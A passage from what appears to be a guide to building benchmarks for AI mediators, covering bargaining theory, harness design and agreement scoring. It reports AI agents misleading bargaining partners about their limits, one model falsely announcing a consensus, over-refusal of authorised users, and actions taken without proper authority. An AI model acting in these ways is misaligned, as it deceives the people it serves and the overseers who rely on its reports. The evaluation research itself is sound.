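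### Why no mediator can always find the deal

Letting each party talk to the mediator privately does not solve the problem in general. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that a mediator that announces a fair price whenever one exists cannot, in general, rely on Ana to confide her true minimum and Ben his true maximum.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each trader knows their own value for the object and only the probabilities of the other's. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within their ranges, which overlap. The traders care only about their expected gain. Taking part is voluntary, so each must expect to do at least as well as their outside option, and nobody outside the deal adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure leads the traders to trade in every case where the buyer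 values the object more than the seller does. According to Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, the key condition is that the gains from trade are uncertain.

The theorem also applies to bargaining through a mediator, because its proof already includes one. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a coordinator who receives a confidential report from each trader, then decides whether they trade and at what price. They show that this coordinator can reproduce the result of any bargaining procedure, however many rounds or private chats it has. The coordinator asks both traders for their true values, works out what each would have said and done in the original procedure, and applies the result. If Ana was acting in her own interest in the original procedure, she cannot gain by lying to the coordinator, because she could have made the same gain by behaving differently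 in that procedure. Therefore, no bargaining procedure can achieve a result that the coordinator cannot.

In the bicycle example, if Ben's price depends on what he reports, he has a reason to report less than the bicycle is worth to him. To remove that reason, the mediator could charge him the lowest amount he could have reported and still got the bicycle, which is Ana's €40. By the same logic, it would have to pay Ana the highest amount she could have reported and still sold, which is Ben's €70. Both would then tell the truth, but the mediator would be €30 short, which is the entire gain from the trade.

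### A ceiling of 84.4%

The size of the loss depends on how the traders' values are distributed. In the standard case, each trader's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the bicycle example, we can let 1 stand for €100.

If $v_1$ is Ana's value and $v_2$ is Ben's, the gain from a trade is the gap $v_2 - v_1$. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in this case, the average gap among the pairs that trade must be at least 1/2 under any procedure that meets their conditions. If Ana and Ben traded whenever Ben's value was higher, the average gap would be only 1/3. Such a procedure must therefore rule out some worthwhile trades, and ruling out those with the smallest gaps loses the least gain.

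Suppose they trade only when the gap is at least $g$. A gap of size $x$ has probability density $1-x$, so the expected gain is

$$\int_g^1 x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{(1-g)^2(1+2g)}{6}.$$

The probability of a trade is $(1-g)^2/2$. Dividing the expected gain by this probability gives an average gap of $(1+2g)/3$, which reaches the required 1/2 when $g = 1/4$. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rule does better. The expected gain at $g = 1/4$ is 9/64, which is 84.4% of the 1/6 expected from trading whenever it is worthwhile.

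| Rule for the bicycle | Pairs that trade | Average gain per pair | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever Ben's value is higher (oracle) | 50% | €16.67 | 100% |
| Trade when Ben's value is at least €25 higher | 28.1% | €14.06 | 84.4% |
| Offer a fixed price of €50 and ask nothing | 25% | €12.50 | 75% |

The last rule gives users no reason to lie, because each only accepts or rejects €50. It achieves 75% of the oracle's gain, so with fully self-interested users, a mediator that asks questions can add at most 9.4 percentage points. If a benchmark reports only the share of the oracle's gain, a good mediator will look mediocre and a useless one will look fairly good.

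To apply the best rule, the mediator can collect both values in private, add €50 to their sum and divide by three to get the price. With values of €40 and €70, the bicycle sells for €53.33. If Ben's value is €60, the mediator has to refuse the sale, even though any price between €40 and €60 would suit both. If it made an exception, users would come to expect more, and honest reports would no longer be in their interest. A language model that keeps looking for an agreement whenever one exists will therefore give self-interested users a reason to lie.

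The traders can reach the same result without a mediator. They each write down a price, and if Ben's is at least as high as Ana's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, Ana asks for two thirds of her value plus €25 and Ben offers two thirds of his plus €8.33. If Ana's value is €40 and Ben's is €70, she asks for €51.67 and he offers €55, so they trade. If Ben's value is €60 instead, he offers only €48.33, and they miss a deal worth €20.

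In a benchmark with separate rewards and overlapping ranges, the ceiling on a mediator's average score is therefore below the oracle score of 100% if the users are self-interested and nobody can check what they say. A mediator that averages 84% in the bicycle game may have done as well as possible. If it averages 95%, the users were probably more candid than self-interest would make them. A mediator may well reach 100% in any single game.

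The 84.4% ceiling is specific to this distribution of values. If Ana's value is always below €50 and Ben's is always above it, a fixed price of €50 works every time and the ceiling is 100%. The ceiling is also 100% in an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, where the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 captures every worthwhile trade. For a finite list of possible values, a builder can calculate the ceiling with linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. The program maximises the expected gain while ensuring that no user profits from a false report or expects to lose by taking part.

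The ceiling also assumes that users reason their way to an equilibrium. Crawford (2015) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that people often do not do this the first time they play a game. In the written-price game, traders who treat the other side's offer as random bargain too hard, and their total gain falls well below the equilibrium level. Traders who expect to face such people bargain more softly, and their total gain ends up well above it. The ceiling is a guide to what a mediator can expect from sophisticated users, and real or simulated users may end up above or below it.

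Another assumption is that users know from the start what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between two parties, proposing terms and helping each gradually learn what a settlement is worth. In the model, this process can always reach an efficient settlement, while a one-off procedure cannot. A builder who lets users discover their preferences from a series of proposals may therefore make more efficient settlements possible, as well as making the conversation more natural.

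### When carrying messages helps

A mediator might still improve on direct talks even if full efficiency is impossible. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) examines this possibility for international disputes and reaches a discouraging result.

Their simplest example has two countries arguing over territory worth 1. Each would win a war with a probability of one half. War would cost the first country 0.1 and the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. The first country demands a share, and the second accepts or fights. The second country always accepts a demand for 0.6. It accepts a demand for the whole territory only if war would cost it 0.5, but that demand gives the first country an average of 0.7, so the first country takes the risk.

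A mediator could prevent half of these crises from ending in war by finding out when war would do the second country little harm and telling the first country, which would then demand only 0.6. But the second country would always say that war would do it little harm, because a demand for 0.6 leaves it with 0.4 instead of nothing. The first country would therefore learn nothing from the mediator and would still demand everything.

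Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this for disputes with a direct conflict of interest, where each side is unsure how much the other would suffer from a war and can always reject a settlement. If the mediator knows only what the parties tell it and has no power over the bargaining itself, mediation and direct talks have exactly the same possible equilibrium outcomes. This holds regardless of the mediator's biases or the use of private channels. The parties have a reason to lie to a mediator that reliably passes on the truth.

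Mediation can help if the mediator has independent information. In 1990, for example, the American envoy Robert Gates brought the leaders of India and Pakistan results from US intelligence and war games, which suggested that neither would benefit from a war. Mediation can also help if the mediator controls the agenda or can offer rewards and threaten punishments, or if the parties mainly need to coordinate.

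Evidence from real disputes is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it. Fey and Ramsay cite a study by Burcu Savun, which estimated that mediators with a great deal of independent information had a 39.7% chance of success, compared with 1.4% for those with none. Her measure of information included trade and alliances with the countries in conflict, which could also give a mediator influence. In their own analysis of 688 disputes, Fey and Ramsay found no significant effect for mediators who only carried information. But the estimate was imprecise (0.39, with a standard error of 0.46), so the effect could still be as large as the 0.68 they found for arbitration and conciliation.

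A mediator test with separate rewards should therefore give the mediator something that the users lack. In the bicycle sale, this could be a record of what similar bicycles have sold for, or the sole right to make proposals. The builder can also add issues on which the users' interests do not conflict, such as the handover date. Yang and Nyarko cite a review of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue still failed to agree on it about one time in five. A mediator can also enter after the users have settled the price, when they have less to lose by being open.

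### What language models do with private information

These theorems describe users who calculate perfectly, but the language models that many benchmarks use as users behave differently. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. There were up to six rounds, and in each one the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

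The researchers ran 80 negotiations per model in each of four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew the range that limit came from. The two ranges never overlapped, so a deal was always possible, and the agents reached one in at least 97.5% of cases.

Standard theory predicts that an agent that knows both limits will take most of the gain. The reverse happened with all five models.

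| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers help explain this. An agent that did not know the other side's limit usually opened near the end of the range that suited it best. In about two thirds of negotiations, this offer was beyond what the other side could accept, compared with 5% to 7% when agents knew both limits. Agents that knew both limits made slightly less demanding opening offers and conceded more, so not knowing the other side's limit had a similar effect to committing to a tough position.

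The agents with more information did try to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), and their averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.3, which corresponds to claims that are technically true but misleading. The exact level is uncertain because another judge, GLM 5.2, found outright lies more often. Only one person, a member of the research team, checked the ratings by hand, on twenty negotiations. The finding on how the gains were divided is firmer because it does not depend on a judge.

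It may not carry over to other rules, though. In the bargaining game of Erdogan and colleagues, where offers alternate, the effect of the seller's extra knowledge depended on who went first. With only two messages and the seller going first, all ten models earned more as sellers when they alone knew both limits than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer went first, nine of the ten earned the same or less as sellers with that advantage.

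Misleading claims can also prevent deals. In one of these negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. The seller repeatedly said that offers were below its cost, although its private notes show that it knew an offer of 25 would make a profit. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25. The seller then turned down a final offer of 26, and both got nothing.

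### What this means for simulated users

A model playing a user who has a price limit will probably mislead the mediator when told to bargain, even if its instructions don't mention lying. How much it misleads varies by model, so a fair comparison needs to test every mediator with the same simulated users and the same instructions about honesty.

Training can greatly change how these users behave. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its own profit. It got better prices, but its honesty rating fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When they trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. A mediator that works well with ordinary models could do much worse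 with models trained in these ways.

Simulated users may also accept agreements that harm them. In the bargaining game of Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers 13 times, although it knew its limit. In 11 of these cases, it had recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. The software blocked all 13 trades. A mediator benchmark needs a similar safeguard, or at least a record of every such acceptance. Otherwise, a mediator could raise its agreement rate by proposing deals that harm careless users.

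Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest replacing one side with scripted bargainers that are truthful, deceptive or rational, which would help separate an agent's skill from its partner's habits. Scripted users would also suit a mediator test. If they are truthful, the oracle's 100% is a fair target, and any shortfall comes from the mediator's questions, reasoning or proposals. The builder can also script users who always exaggerate their limits by a fixed amount, to see whether the mediator notices and still finds a deal.

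## Arranging the chats and the turns

Software called the harness carries the users' messages, whether the users are played by people, scripts or language models. It shows each party only what they are allowed to see, decides whose turn it is, applies the rules for proposals and ends the conversation. A fault in the harness can look like a fault in the mediator. For example, if the harness copies Ana's message about the hospital into Ben's chat, Ben learns about her appointment even though the mediator never mentioned it.

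### Keeping the chats apart

A safe design stores one transcript per user and builds each party's view from scratch on every turn. Ana and Ben each see only their own facts and transcript, while the mediator sees the flights and both transcripts. The simulators for Ana and Ben run as separate language model calls with no shared memory, so neither has access to what the other has read.

The mediator's reasoning must stay out of both chats. In *MASBench* (2026), two agents pool private facts to answer a question, and each marks off part of its reply as the only part its partner sees. The builder has to decide what happens when a model omits the markers, because sending the whole reply would expose its reasoning.

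Information can also pass from one user to another through shared memory and messages between agents, as Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) point out in *PiSAs*, a privacy benchmark for systems with several users. The rules of the test can disclose information too. If the software tells Ben that Ana has rejected the evening flights, he knows that something rules out the evening for her. If Ana's chat numbers its messages by the overall turn, a jump from 4 to 11 shows her how long the mediator spent with Ben.

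Such faults can occur even when the final agreement is good. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that a harness can return a correct answer after leaking context to the wrong agent, and that most safety benchmarks score only the final output or end state.

Planting a marker phrase is an easy way to check for leaks. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) hides strings with a random six-character ending in files that an agent can read, then searches nine output channels for exact copies. There are about 2.2 billion possible endings, so a match can be traced to a single task. In tasks with several sessions, the software also records the session where the string first appeared.

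A builder can also use that study's method to test the harness instead of the agent. The builder replaces the mediator with a script that sends fixed sentences and never repeats what the users say. Ana and Ben each get a different marker among their private facts and state it in their own chat. If Ana's marker then appears in Ben's view, the software put it there. The builder should search for the markers in the exact text sent to each model, since Ben's simulator might receive Ana's marker and never mention it. An exact search would miss a paraphrase, but faulty software usually copies text word for word.

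### The turn loop

The loop below runs one conversation. The function `next_party` contains the turn rule.

```
chat   = {Ana: [], Ben: []}     # one transcript per user
offer  = none                   # joint proposal awaiting answers
answer = {}

repeat up to MAX_TURNS times:
    party = next_party(turn_rule, offer, answer)

    if party is the mediator:
        view = mediator_facts + chat[Ana] + chat[Ben]
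    else:
        view = facts[party] + chat[party]
    save(party, view)           # for the marker search

    move = get_legal_move(party, view, MAX_RETRIES)
    if move is none:
        stop with "invalid move"

    if move is a message or a partial proposal:
        add it to the one chat it belongs to
    if move is a joint proposal:
        offer = move
        answer = {}
        add each user's part of it to that user's chat
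    if move is an acceptance or a rejection:
        add it to chat[party]
        answer[party] = move
        if both users have answered:
            if both accepted: stop with "agreement"
            offer = none

stop with "out of turns"
```

While an offer is open, `next_party` gives the turn to a user who has not yet answered it. Neither user sees the other's answer. The software waits for both answers before it clears a rejected offer, so the mediator learns what each user thought of it. Stopping at the first rejection would save a turn, but the mediator would hear less from the other user.

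### Whose turn it is

The turn rule decides which mistakes a mediator has the chance to make.

| Turn rule | What it adds to the test | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | Runs that are easy to repeat and compare | The choice of whom to contact |
| The mediator chooses whom to address | The chance to neglect a user or consult them in a poor order | The users' initiative, if they can only reply |
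| Both users write, then the mediator acts | Conflicting messages that arrive together | The temptation to act after hearing from one user |
| Free timing | Decisions about when to write and when to wait | Repeatability, and a clean separation of quality from speed |

If a benchmark makes the mediator alternate between two users, Ana and Ben, it can never catch GPT-3's mistake of consulting only one of them. In Lin and colleagues' own runs with models, all three parties took turns, but the mediator chose whom to write to. Ben could still volunteer information on his regular turns, so neglecting him did less damage than it would in real life.

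When the mediator is free to choose which user to message, its neglect of a user has its full effect. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduced PeopleJoin, in which the agent starts work when somebody writes to it. It can then search for people, send messages and think until it decides to wait for a reply. A mediator test should also let users write first now and then, so that Ben can report that his interview has moved.

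Letting both users write at once is easy to get wrong, because software usually calls one model after the other. If the software displays Ana's message in a shared space before running Ben's simulator, the simulator can respond to it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) avoids this by holding back the first message until both are ready, so each agent writes using only what it knew at the end of the previous round.

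The mediator has to read the two users' messages in some order. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models conflicting requests from two people with equal authority and ran every case in both orders. Responses that took a side favoured the person who came first 52.5% of the time. The effect was small, but it varied between pairs of roles, so a benchmark builder should run each scenario in both orders.

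The order of offers can matter much more. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), average camera prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where agents shopped on behalf of customers, every model tested tended to take the first proposal it received, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 100% of the time under some conditions. If simulated users do the same, a mediator that proposes something quickly will get a high agreement rate even if it hasn't asked good questions.

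Free timing is closest to how people use chat programs. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) present an agent that plays the party game Mafia in a group chat without turns, so it has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. A mediator with free timing might be about to propose morning flights to Ana when Ben writes that mornings are impossible.

Such interruptions are hard for agents. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents that hand parts of a task to helper programs. All nine did worse when the helpers' results arrived one by one during the work, completing 26.0% of tasks on average, compared with 29.7% when the results arrived in batches. Messages from people differ from program results, but a mediator also has to revise a plan it has already started to carry out.

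With free timing, a slow model or a busy server can lower the score. *GPTNT* (2026), in which two agents defuse a bomb in a computer game, therefore has two settings. The clock either runs while the models generate their replies, or stops during generation and moves forward a fixed amount per turn. Running both settings separates the ability to reason accurately from the ability to reason quickly.

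### Proposals and acceptance

The software needs an exact record of what the users have agreed to, and ordinary language is often unclear. "Friday afternoon sounds good" might be an acceptance or just encouragement. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two agents negotiate a job offer in a fixed format. Each turn contains a message, an offer with a value for every issue, and two yes-or-no fields, one for accepting and one for walking away.

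Replies in this format can contradict themselves. A simulated Ana might write that she cannot make the flight but mark it as accepted, much as Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers after advising against them in its own explanations. The builder needs a rule for such cases, and asking Ana to confirm is safer than trusting either part of her reply.

Partial proposals distort scores unless the benchmark limits their number or penalizes each one. In the flight task, a mediator could otherwise offer Ana her 30 flights one after another, do the same with Ben, and combine the flights they responded to best. It would reach a good agreement but exhaust the users' patience.

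Joint proposals protect users from a mediator that declares success too early, but they can also hide that fault. In the meeting task of Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark for agents with several users, the assistant ends the conversation by reporting a final time, and the users do not vote on it. In one conversation, Llama 3 70B suggested Wednesday at 10:30, and Rupert, a required participant, replied that he was free that day only at 11:00 or 14:00. The model announced a consensus on 10:30 anyway and told Rupert that the time worked for him.

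Under a joint-proposal rule, Rupert would have rejected 10:30 and the conversation would have continued. If it had then reached a good result, the final score would not have reflected the mistake. A builder can keep the rule and still catch such mistakes by counting the proposals that contradict something a user has already said.

### Invalid moves, limits and costs

Models sometimes make moves that the rules do not allow, such as accepting when there is no offer. Lin and colleagues return an error message and let the model try again. Jhamtani and colleagues allow up to three more attempts after an unreadable action, then end the session if those fail. Yang and colleagues give no credit for malformed output.

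A strict rule on invalid moves partly measures whether a model can follow a format, while a lenient one can hide that a model would need constant supervision. The builder should therefore report the rate of invalid moves separately. When Yang and colleagues checked three models on cases with conflicting instructions, at least 98% of the outputs were well formed, so formatting could not explain the models' low accuracy. The builder should also record which party made each invalid move, because a simulated user's formatting errors are weak evidence about the mediator.

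Whether a test limits messages or minutes can greatly change its result. Sehgal and colleagues ran their job negotiation between two copies of the chat version of GPT-5.1. With a limit of five to nine messages, the agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of cases. The researchers then limited the time to four, five or six minutes instead, and deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute. Agents told the limit only at the start reached a deal in 4% of cases. This rose to 32% when every message came with the time remaining.

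The offers were about equally good in both timed versions, so the agents without the countdown did not bargain worse. They let time run out while acceptable offers were still available. Other models and ways of presenting the deadline gave mixed results, and repeating the original limit on every turn did not reliably help. A mediator benchmark should therefore state whether the agent and the users can see how much time or how many turns they have left, because a low agreement rate may only mean that nobody knew the chat was about to end.

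Private chats also use up a turn limit faster than a shared chat does. With ten messages, a mediator can write to Ana and Ben privately five times each, whereas in a shared chat all ten reach both of them. Comparing the two arrangements at the same limit therefore puts private chats at a disadvantage.

Penalising messages discourages an agent from asking too many questions, but each way of measuring communication has a drawback. Jhamtani and colleagues report the number of messages, the number of words and the number of people contacted. Counting messages favours an agent that packs six questions into one message, while counting words favours one that gives no explanations. Counting people makes sense in an organisation, but not in a mediator test, where the agent has to consult both users. Yang and colleagues count a meeting's turns only if the agent succeeds, so a weak model that solves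 only the easy cases can look efficient.

### Muses-Bench

Muses-Bench is the broadest published test of agents that serve several users, with results for 26 models. Each user has a private context, a level of authority and a private session with the agent. Authorised users can also see a shared context, such as a calendar.

In each cycle of the interaction, all users first submit messages through their private sessions, so the agent never has to choose whom to listen to. The agent reads these messages together with the shared context, then acts, which includes deciding what to write into the shared context. Each user then receives the results of their own requests and any shared changes they are allowed to see.

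Current chat interfaces have roles for the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant, but none for a second user. Yang and colleagues therefore put all the users' messages in the single user role and label each message with its sender. They tried three kinds of label (a phrase with "says", a name with a colon, and tags), and the privacy results were similar for all three. Since these labels are ordinary text, a user could type one to impersonate someone else. The harness should therefore add the labels itself and remove any that users type.

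The benchmark has three scenarios, each with its own rules for settling conflicts.

In the instruction scenario, users of different rank make requests that may conflict. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. In 304 cases the agent has to choose which requests to follow, and in 1,298 it has to carry them out under checkable conditions such as a word limit. The agent sees all the requests together and answers once, so the scenario tests whether it can keep track of who asked for what and who has priority, but not whether it can handle separate conversations.

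In the access scenario (216 cases), the agent guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get it by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users to whom the agent disclosed nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who got what they asked for.

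In the meeting scenario (216 cases), the agent has to find a time that suits every required participant. In half the cases the participants state all their constraints at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask for some of them.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1% |
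| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9% |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scheduled the largest share of meetings, 80.1%. Its success rate fell from 85.2% (92 of 108 meetings) when participants disclosed all their constraints to 75.0% (81 of 108) when they disclosed only some. Chance could explain much of the gap for this one model, but the general pattern is more convincing because most of the 26 models showed a drop.

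The privacy results depend on when the conversation stops. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 after one round and 91.1 after ten. In a one-round test, it would have scored almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 99.9. But GPT-5.6 Sol's utility score was only 60.4, so it failed about four in ten of the people entitled to the information. A test that measured only privacy would give this over-refusal a high score.

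### What the control runs add

Yang and colleagues also reran parts of the benchmark on four older models with some of the users removed. These runs are especially useful for designing a test with separate chats, because they show how much an agent's behaviour towards one user depends on who else is in the conversation.

In the access scenario, GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when several users were present but served only 60.3% of authorised requests. When each user was alone with the agent, it served 99.5% of authorised requests, but its privacy score fell to 68.1. Suspicious requests seem to have made it refuse some authorised ones too, and the presence of legitimate users seems to have made it more likely to follow the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead had a higher privacy score when each user was alone (89.6) than when several were present (78.3). We therefore can't use results from a prompt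 that combines all the users to predict how a model would behave in private chats.

In the meeting scenario, Yang and colleagues replaced the participants with one organiser who answered from everyone's calendars. The constraints stayed the same, but success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all constraints were available at the start. They conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. This is plausible, but one organiser also gives more consistent answers than several simulated participants, each of whom may misstate a constraint or bargain badly.

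The scores depend partly on which model simulates the users. DeepSeek-V3 played them in the main experiments. Replacing it with the weaker GPT-4o mini lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model being tested and the amount of disclosure. GLM-5.3's 80.1% therefore applies only to tests with DeepSeek-V3 as the users.

Muses-Bench has private sessions but only partly tests separate chats. In the conversation with Rupert, the assistant mentioned his system maintenance in a message addressed to all six participants. The participants could read each other's replies to the same proposal, much as in a group chat. A mediator using private channels would have to decide whether to mention the maintenance.

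The benchmark also doesn't test how an agent should balance wishes of equal standing when no rule settles the conflict. In its tasks, the agent must follow the instruction from the user with more authority, use a list to determine who may see the confidential material, and arrange a meeting that suits every required participant. Ana and Ben have no such rule for deciding whether his cheaper fare is worth her earlier start.

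### Other people as sources, and everyone in one conversation

PeopleJoin uses separate chats but has only one principal. An employee asks the agent a question, and the agent looks for the answer in that employee's documents and in one-to-one chats with up to 19 colleagues. The colleagues hold information but want nothing for themselves, and the agent does not need their consent to answer. Some colleagues know only who else to ask, and for 9% of the 500 questions nobody has the information.

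The agent scored 54.8 out of 100 with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. An agent that sent the original question once to every colleague scored 34.6, and one that contacted nobody scored 19.2. Choosing whom to ask and following up on the answers therefore improved the score. Jhamtani and colleagues also read 40 of the agent's imperfect conversations. In 30%, it had missed a relevant person and given a wrong answer. In another 25%, its questions were so narrow or badly worded that colleagues thought they had nothing relevant. The researchers then had people play one colleague in each of 100 tasks. The agent scored 50 with these people and 44 when all the colleagues were simulated.

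PeopleJoin is a good example of how to test questions and follow-ups, but an agent could do well on it and still be a poor mediator, because the agent never has to tell a colleague that somebody else's needs conflict with theirs or persuade two people to accept the same plan.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead puts all the users in the same room, talking to a voice assistant. Each user has their own goals and permissions. A parent who has to reach the airport by 10:00 may be giving instructions while a child asks to stop at a park. The assistant succeeds only if it meets every user's requirements, respects everyone's permissions and keeps private matters private. Each session can last up to 30 minutes of simulated time and ends early after ten minutes of silence.

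The harness keeps a separate record of what each simulated user has heard. If someone interrupts the assistant, the record contains only the words it spoke before the interruption. Text benchmarks that let parties write at any time could likewise show each party only the messages that had arrived when it began to write.

Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest completion rate on cases that needed only conversation, at 62.24%. GPT-Realtime-2 had the highest rate on cases that also required actions such as changing a booking, at 65.44%, but that figure includes runs in which the assistant reached the right result after acting without proper authority. Without those runs, its rate is 52.5%.

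To see how much of the difficulty came from people talking over each other, Lin, Chen and colleagues rearranged the overlapping speech so that MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best open-weight model, received it one turn at a time. Its success rate rose from 19.39% to 26.79%. Adding labels for the speaker and the person addressed, and then a structured summary of each request, raised it to 31.38%, but more than two thirds of the sessions still failed.

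## Scoring the agreement

Once both users have accepted a joint proposal, the benchmark has to score their agreement. DialOp adds the two users' points together, but the total can be high even when one user gets a poor deal, so the benchmark's builder also needs to know what the agreement is worth to each user.

### Four pairs of flights, compared

The two-flight game used earlier to explain DialOp's reward has four possible pairs of flights, and flight A1 makes Ana miss her hospital appointment. If the friends split the points for landing close together equally, each pair has a value for Ana and a value for Ben. Suppose each friend also has an outside option (another plan for the weekend), worth 5 points to Ana and 6 to Ben.

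| Flights | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total | Value to the worse-off friend | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14 | 4.5 | Excluded |
| A1 and B2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 | Excluded |
| A2 and B1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 |
| A2 and B2 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 16 | 6.5 | 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 |

The agreement rate is the share of conversations that end in a deal. Computing it doesn't require knowing anyone's preferences, but it counts all four pairs equally, even A1 and B2, the worst pair for both friends. The rate can also fall while results improve. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes training a small model to book meetings for one user. A version that had only practised haggling over prices booked 92% of meetings but got the best available slot in only 16% of games. The version trained on calendars booked 74% and got the best slot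 in 38%. Unbooked meetings scored zero, so the figures imply that the share of games ending in the worst slot fell from about 55% to 9%.

The agreement with the highest total value is A2 and B2. Total value measures how much the friends gain together, regardless of how they divide it. Moving from A2 and B1 to A2 and B2 counts as an improvement because Ana gains two points and Ben loses one.

Scoring by the worse-off user's value makes A2 and B1 the best agreement, with 7.5 points for each friend. This measure protects whichever user does worse, but it ignores large gains for the other. For example, an agreement worth 7.5 points to each friend would rank above one worth 7.4 to one friend and 20 to the other.

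An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other agreement would make one user better off without harming the other. Three of the four pairs pass this test. The fourth, A1 and B2, fails because every other pair is better for both friends. The test does not help to choose among the three that pass. In the bicycle sale, every price between €40 and €70 is efficient, including the prices that give one side the whole gain.

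An agreement is individually rational if it gives each user at least as much as their outside option. The pair A1 and B1 gives Ana 4.5 points, half a point less than her other plan for the weekend, so it is not individually rational. A mediator that persuaded Ana to accept it would still get a respectable 0.78 on DialOp's scale, even though she would be worse off.

The Nash product, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the users' gains over their outside options:

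$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B).$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values of the agreement to Ana and Ben, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their outside options. The product is zero if either user gains nothing, so it favours agreements that benefit both. Maximising it selects A2 and B1.

The software must discard agreements that are not individually rational before multiplying the gains. The pair A1 and B2 leaves Ana 2.5 points below her outside option and Ben 1.5 points below his, and the product of these losses is also 3.75. If the software did not discard it, the worst pair would tie with the best. The result also depends on accurate outside options. If both were zero, the product would be 61.75 for A2 and B2 and 56.25 for A2 and B1, which reverses the ranking.

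A score can also measure the distance from an oracle, but the builder first has to decide what the oracle maximises. A mediator that arranges A2 and B1 matches an oracle that maximises the worse-off friend's value, but falls one point short of one that maximises total value. An oracle that sees everything, like the one in *CalBench* (2026), a test of calendar agents, may set a target that no agent can reach on average, as with the 84.4% ceiling in the bicycle game. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, in which an agent haggles with a simulated counterpart that follows fixed, partly random rules. Because the researchers know these rules, they can compute the best policy against them. They stress that this policy is optimal only for their simulator and may not be the best way to negotiate with people.

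### Can two people's values be added?

Adding the friends' points assumes that a point means the same to both of them. This is true by definition in DialOp, because the software generates both sets of preferences, but real people's preferences have no common unit.

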